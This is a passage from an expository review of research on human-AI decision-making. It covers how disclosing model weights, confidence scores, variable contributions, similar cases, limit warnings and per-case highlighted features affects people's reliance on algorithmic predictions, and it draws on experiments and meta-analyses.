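*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) gives a separate argument for this kind of instruction. It compares asking people for a full forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for facts it hasn't used. In both cases, the answer then goes into the algorithm. People are inconsistent, so the manager who forecasts 70 from the shared facts today might forecast 60 or 80 tomorrow. A full forecast includes this random error along with the useful information about the promotion. The adjustment of 40 leaves this error out, and the algorithm handles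 the shared facts better anyway.

These results are some of the best evidence that disclosure can help people follow the right predictions, but they concern the variables' names, not their weights. This may partly explain why the apartment experiments found so little effect, since even their black-box screens listed the variables.

In principle, seeing the weights as well could have helped Balakrishnan's participants further, because a model can partly account for a fact that isn't on its list of variables. Suppose a model predicts a shop's sales using website visits but not promotions, and a promotion adds 40 sales and brings 500 extra visits. If the weight on visits is 0.05, the model has already added 25 sales, so the manager should add only 15. A manager who knew the weight could work this out, but one who knew only that promotions weren't on the list would add 40 and overshoot by 25.

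It is doubtful that many people would do that calculation. In the apartment experiments, few people seem to have used the weights even to calculate the prediction, which is a simpler task. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the correlation between the two. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

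Showing weights could also encourage users to make the wrong kind of adjustment. The allocators at Tapestry often overruled a forecast because of a story about sales that the moving average already included. An allocator who knew that it had rained all week had information the model lacked, but one who felt that last week mattered less was replacing the model's weight with her own. In Balakrishnan's third experiment, people were told to avoid this second kind of adjustment.

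### Confidence scores and the contributions of variables

People without private information may still be able to improve on a model by following it when it is likely to be right and using their own judgment when it isn't. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration…*, compared two displays that might help them do this, a confidence score and a chart of how much each variable contributed to the prediction.

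In the first experiment, 72 participants on Mechanical Turk predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, including age, occupation and education. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they answered 40 more, each time giving their own answer before choosing between it and the model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Participants gained five cents for each correct answer and lost two for each wrong one.

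People who saw the confidence scores followed the model more when its confidence was high. This happened even in a version where they had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its answer. But their final answers weren't significantly more accurate.

There was little accuracy to gain from knowing when to trust the model. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The confidence scores matched the model's real accuracy well, so it would have been right in about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of cases in the five bands, or 75% overall. Suppose a user is right 65% of the time in every band. They do best by using their own answer only in the lowest band, which raises overall accuracy to 77%. If the user also finds the cases in that band harder and gets only 55% of them right, they gain nothing by doing so.

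Some participants also knew marital status, which the screen labeled as extra information that their model didn't use. But leaving it out had reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83% on ordinary cases, so it was hardly the kind of decisive fact that would justify overriding a prediction.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the chart of contributions. They reasoned that when a model is unsure, no variable should stand out, and users might notice this and trust the prediction less. They found no perceptible effect of this kind. Their experiments were small, with only nine people in each version of the first, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

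The reasoning behind the chart also has a weakness, because long bars don't always mean a confident prediction. If one variable in a logistic regression contributes +2.0, another contributes −1.9, and the rest is zero, the sum is 0.1 and the predicted probability is about 52%. The chart has two long bars, but the prediction is little better than a guess. With contributions of +2.0 and +1.0, one bar is the same length and the other is shorter, but the probability is about 95%. Users could add up the bars to find the model's confidence, but a confidence score shows it directly. If a model predicts a number, such as a price, the contributions add up to the prediction and don't show how uncertain it is.

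Confidence scores help only as far as they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. The study measured that tracking as the chance that an AI is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. According to the fitted equations, when this chance was 0.1 higher, the odds that a person with the AI's help would be more accurate than both the AI alone and the person alone were about 1.5 times as high. Joint accuracy also improved by about two percentage points relative to the better of the two.

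Even good scores may not overcome people's overconfidence in their own judgment. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people didn't respond enough to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was and less because they had a low opinion of the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its predictions, though showing those predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the work. Weights describe the model, so showing them wouldn't obviously stop people from overestimating their own information.

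### What users have to know already

Users can recognise a bad reason only if they know something about the subject. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested four kinds of explanation on two tasks. Most people have some ideas about the first, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, but very few about the second, predicting what kind of trees cover a patch of land. The explanations showed the overall importance of each variable, its contribution to one prediction, similar past cases, or changes that would have altered the prediction.

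Wang and Yin tested whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, the display of each variable's contribution did best. It is the closest of the four displays to what a user gets by applying a list of weights to one case.

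The two tasks differed in more than how much people knew about them, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) avoided this problem by varying knowledge within one task. Non-experts invested in loans with the help of an AI assistant, and some of them also received knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as useful. Those who received it relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and they also reported trusting it less.

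Here lower trust went with better judgment about when to follow the advice, so a designer who looked only at trust ratings would have mistaken the improvement for a failure. The better judgment didn't make people better investors overall, though, because an investor who avoids a bad recommendation still has to find a good loan.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance…* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they decided whether to accept an AI's predictions. Three kinds of intuition led people to overrule the AI: a feeling about the right answer, views about which variables ought to matter, and recognition of a limit in what the AI could do.

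Explanations based on variables should have helped with the second kind, but they increased over-reliance and didn't improve people's decisions. People who saw examples of similar past cases made better decisions than people who saw variables, and together with the AI they did better than either people or the AI alone.

One possible reason is that variables and examples give users different opportunities to notice an error. When a model wrongly predicts a low income, the chart may show that it counted a short education and a junior job against the person. These are generally good reasons to predict a low income, so the user sees nothing to object to. But if the user is shown five similar people and four had high incomes, that is some evidence that the prediction is wrong. A model can weight every variable reasonably and still be wrong about a particular case, and users can't tell this from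 the weights. Bansal and colleagues' participants, who accepted more wrong answers when the AI gave reasons, often faced this problem.

Wang and Yin's results are more favourable to showing variables than Chen and colleagues' are. The two studies used different tasks and showed the explanations in different ways. Chen and colleagues also used a think-aloud method to find out how people reason, which isn't the best way to estimate an average effect. Together, the studies suggest that people need to know the subject to spot an error in an explanation, but that knowing it is often not enough.

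### Clinicians with a biased model

Medicine should be a favourable setting, since clinicians know the subject well. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases included an AI's predictions, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

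The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI. With a biased model, the highlights could fall on parts of the image unrelated to the disease. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
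|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations hardly protected clinicians from the biased model. The improvement of about two points could be due to chance, and even if it was real, clinicians would still have done much better with no AI. About two-thirds of them hadn't known that an AI could be biased in this way, so many may not have been looking for it.

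A highlighted X-ray is a poor substitute for a list of variables because it can show which parts of the image affected the prediction, but not how. A clear model with a large weight on "aged 80 or older" would have made the bias much easier to see, just as the pneumonia models made the asthma pattern easier to see. The study therefore shows that expertise doesn't make up for a vague explanation, but it doesn't show whether the same clinicians would have caught the problem in a list of weights.

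### Telling users what a model can't do

A designer can also tell users about a model's limits directly, instead of leaving them to work these out from an explanation. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's predictions about whether skin lesions were melanoma. Everyone saw the same screen, which showed a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most.

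The researchers varied only what people learned beforehand. One group saw no examples. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unsure ones, or one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. People then rated 15 cases, and those who estimated the predictions' quality more accurately earned a bonus.

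Only the warning about limits reliably affected how closely people's ratings matched the AI's real performance, and it did so for ratings of individual cases but not for trust in the system as a whole. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in their answers than anything they had learned beforehand. Yet they didn't get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases, perhaps because 15 is too few.

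People also had difficulty distinguishing their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. Because nobody had to make a diagnosis, the study measured stated trust, not reliance. The study's result fits with the last apartment experiment, where a red warning got people to correct the model's overpricing. But that warning appeared above the specific flats the model had got wrong, which is much more useful than learning only that small changes to a photo can mislead a model.

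### A few facts chosen for each case

If too much information distracts people, a tool could show less of it and choose what to show for each case. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this approach in theory in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Their algorithm picks out a few facts, and the person makes the decision from those facts and anything else they know. Because the algorithm gives no prediction, the person can't average it with their own estimate.

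How well highlighting facts works depends on how users interpret the choice of facts. A "naive" user learns from the highlighted facts but treats the choice as arbitrary. A "sophisticated" user also considers why the algorithm chose them. If a tool highlights a job applicant's experience and languages but not their education, the naive user guesses that their education is typical of people with that experience. The sophisticated user infers that their education wasn't worth highlighting. Formally, the naive user's belief is P(x | highlighted facts), while the sophisticated user's is P(x | highlighted facts, and the algorithm chose these facts).

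Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy for choosing which facts to highlight for sophisticated users can be computationally intractable. Such a policy can also do arbitrarily badly with naive users, who don't infer anything from the facts it leaves out. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive users, for whom the problem is tractable if the number of highlighted facts is capped.

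They illustrate this with a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, using the price and 43 other facts about each home. Highlighting up to ten facts chosen for each home cut the loss, their measure of how bad the decisions were, by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing all 43.

Users can make a better prediction from ten facts than from 43 that include those ten. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 in an area where the average is $300,000. A user would add $100,000 for its size and subtract $50,000 for its old kitchen, because old kitchens usually go with cheaper houses, but this buyer didn't mind the kitchen. A user told only about the size would get the price right, while one told about both would guess $50,000 too low.

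The algorithm can leave out the kitchen only if it has information showing that the kitchen is misleading in this case. In Guo and Spiess's model, the algorithm has the full record of each case, which in the housing data includes the price. The simulation therefore seems to give it an advantage that a real tool would lack, since nobody needs help estimating a price that the tool already has. The users were also simulated, and they combined the facts using a formula. Showing different facts for different cases is promising, but nobody should expect the same gains from real people.

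At the other extreme, a fixed list of weights is the same for every case. Most of the list is unremarkable for an ordinary flat. But with the flat that had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, the user needed to notice both the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and how badly they fitted together.

### Joint accuracy across many studies

Meta-analyses give some idea of how often explanations improve decisions in practice. They use two standards, augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that a person does better with an AI than alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. If a person is right 65% of the time, the AI 75% and the two together 72%, there is augmentation of seven points but no synergy, because the person would have done better by copying the AI.

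*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI. But it found no effect from adding explanations to the same predictions, so the improvement came mostly from the predictions themselves. Haag's more recent analysis found a slight gain from explained advice over unexplained advice.

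In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When humans alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either, presumably because such people can better tell which advice to ignore. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

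*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as researchers publish new studies, covers a more recent and almost entirely different set of studies and finds the same overall pattern of augmentation without synergy. It differs on explanations, finding greater augmentation in studies that included them (p = 0.002). But those studies may also have differed from the others in their tasks or in how good the AI was. Greater augmentation also doesn't require better judgment about when to follow the AI, because people can gain by following a stronger AI more often.

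Newer explanations, which language models write in ordinary prose, don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read explanations written to be especially persuasive or unpersuasive. Some of the 24 were probably lucky, since a person who overrules an AI at random on a few cases will sometimes be more accurate than it.

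These averages cover many laboratory tasks in which people had no private information, so they often had little to add. Wang and colleagues found a better result in a field experiment on loan applications, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes. They varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations, so the collaboration didn't depend on seeing the rationale. The gains were larger when evaluators treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign of a flawed recommendation and overrode it.
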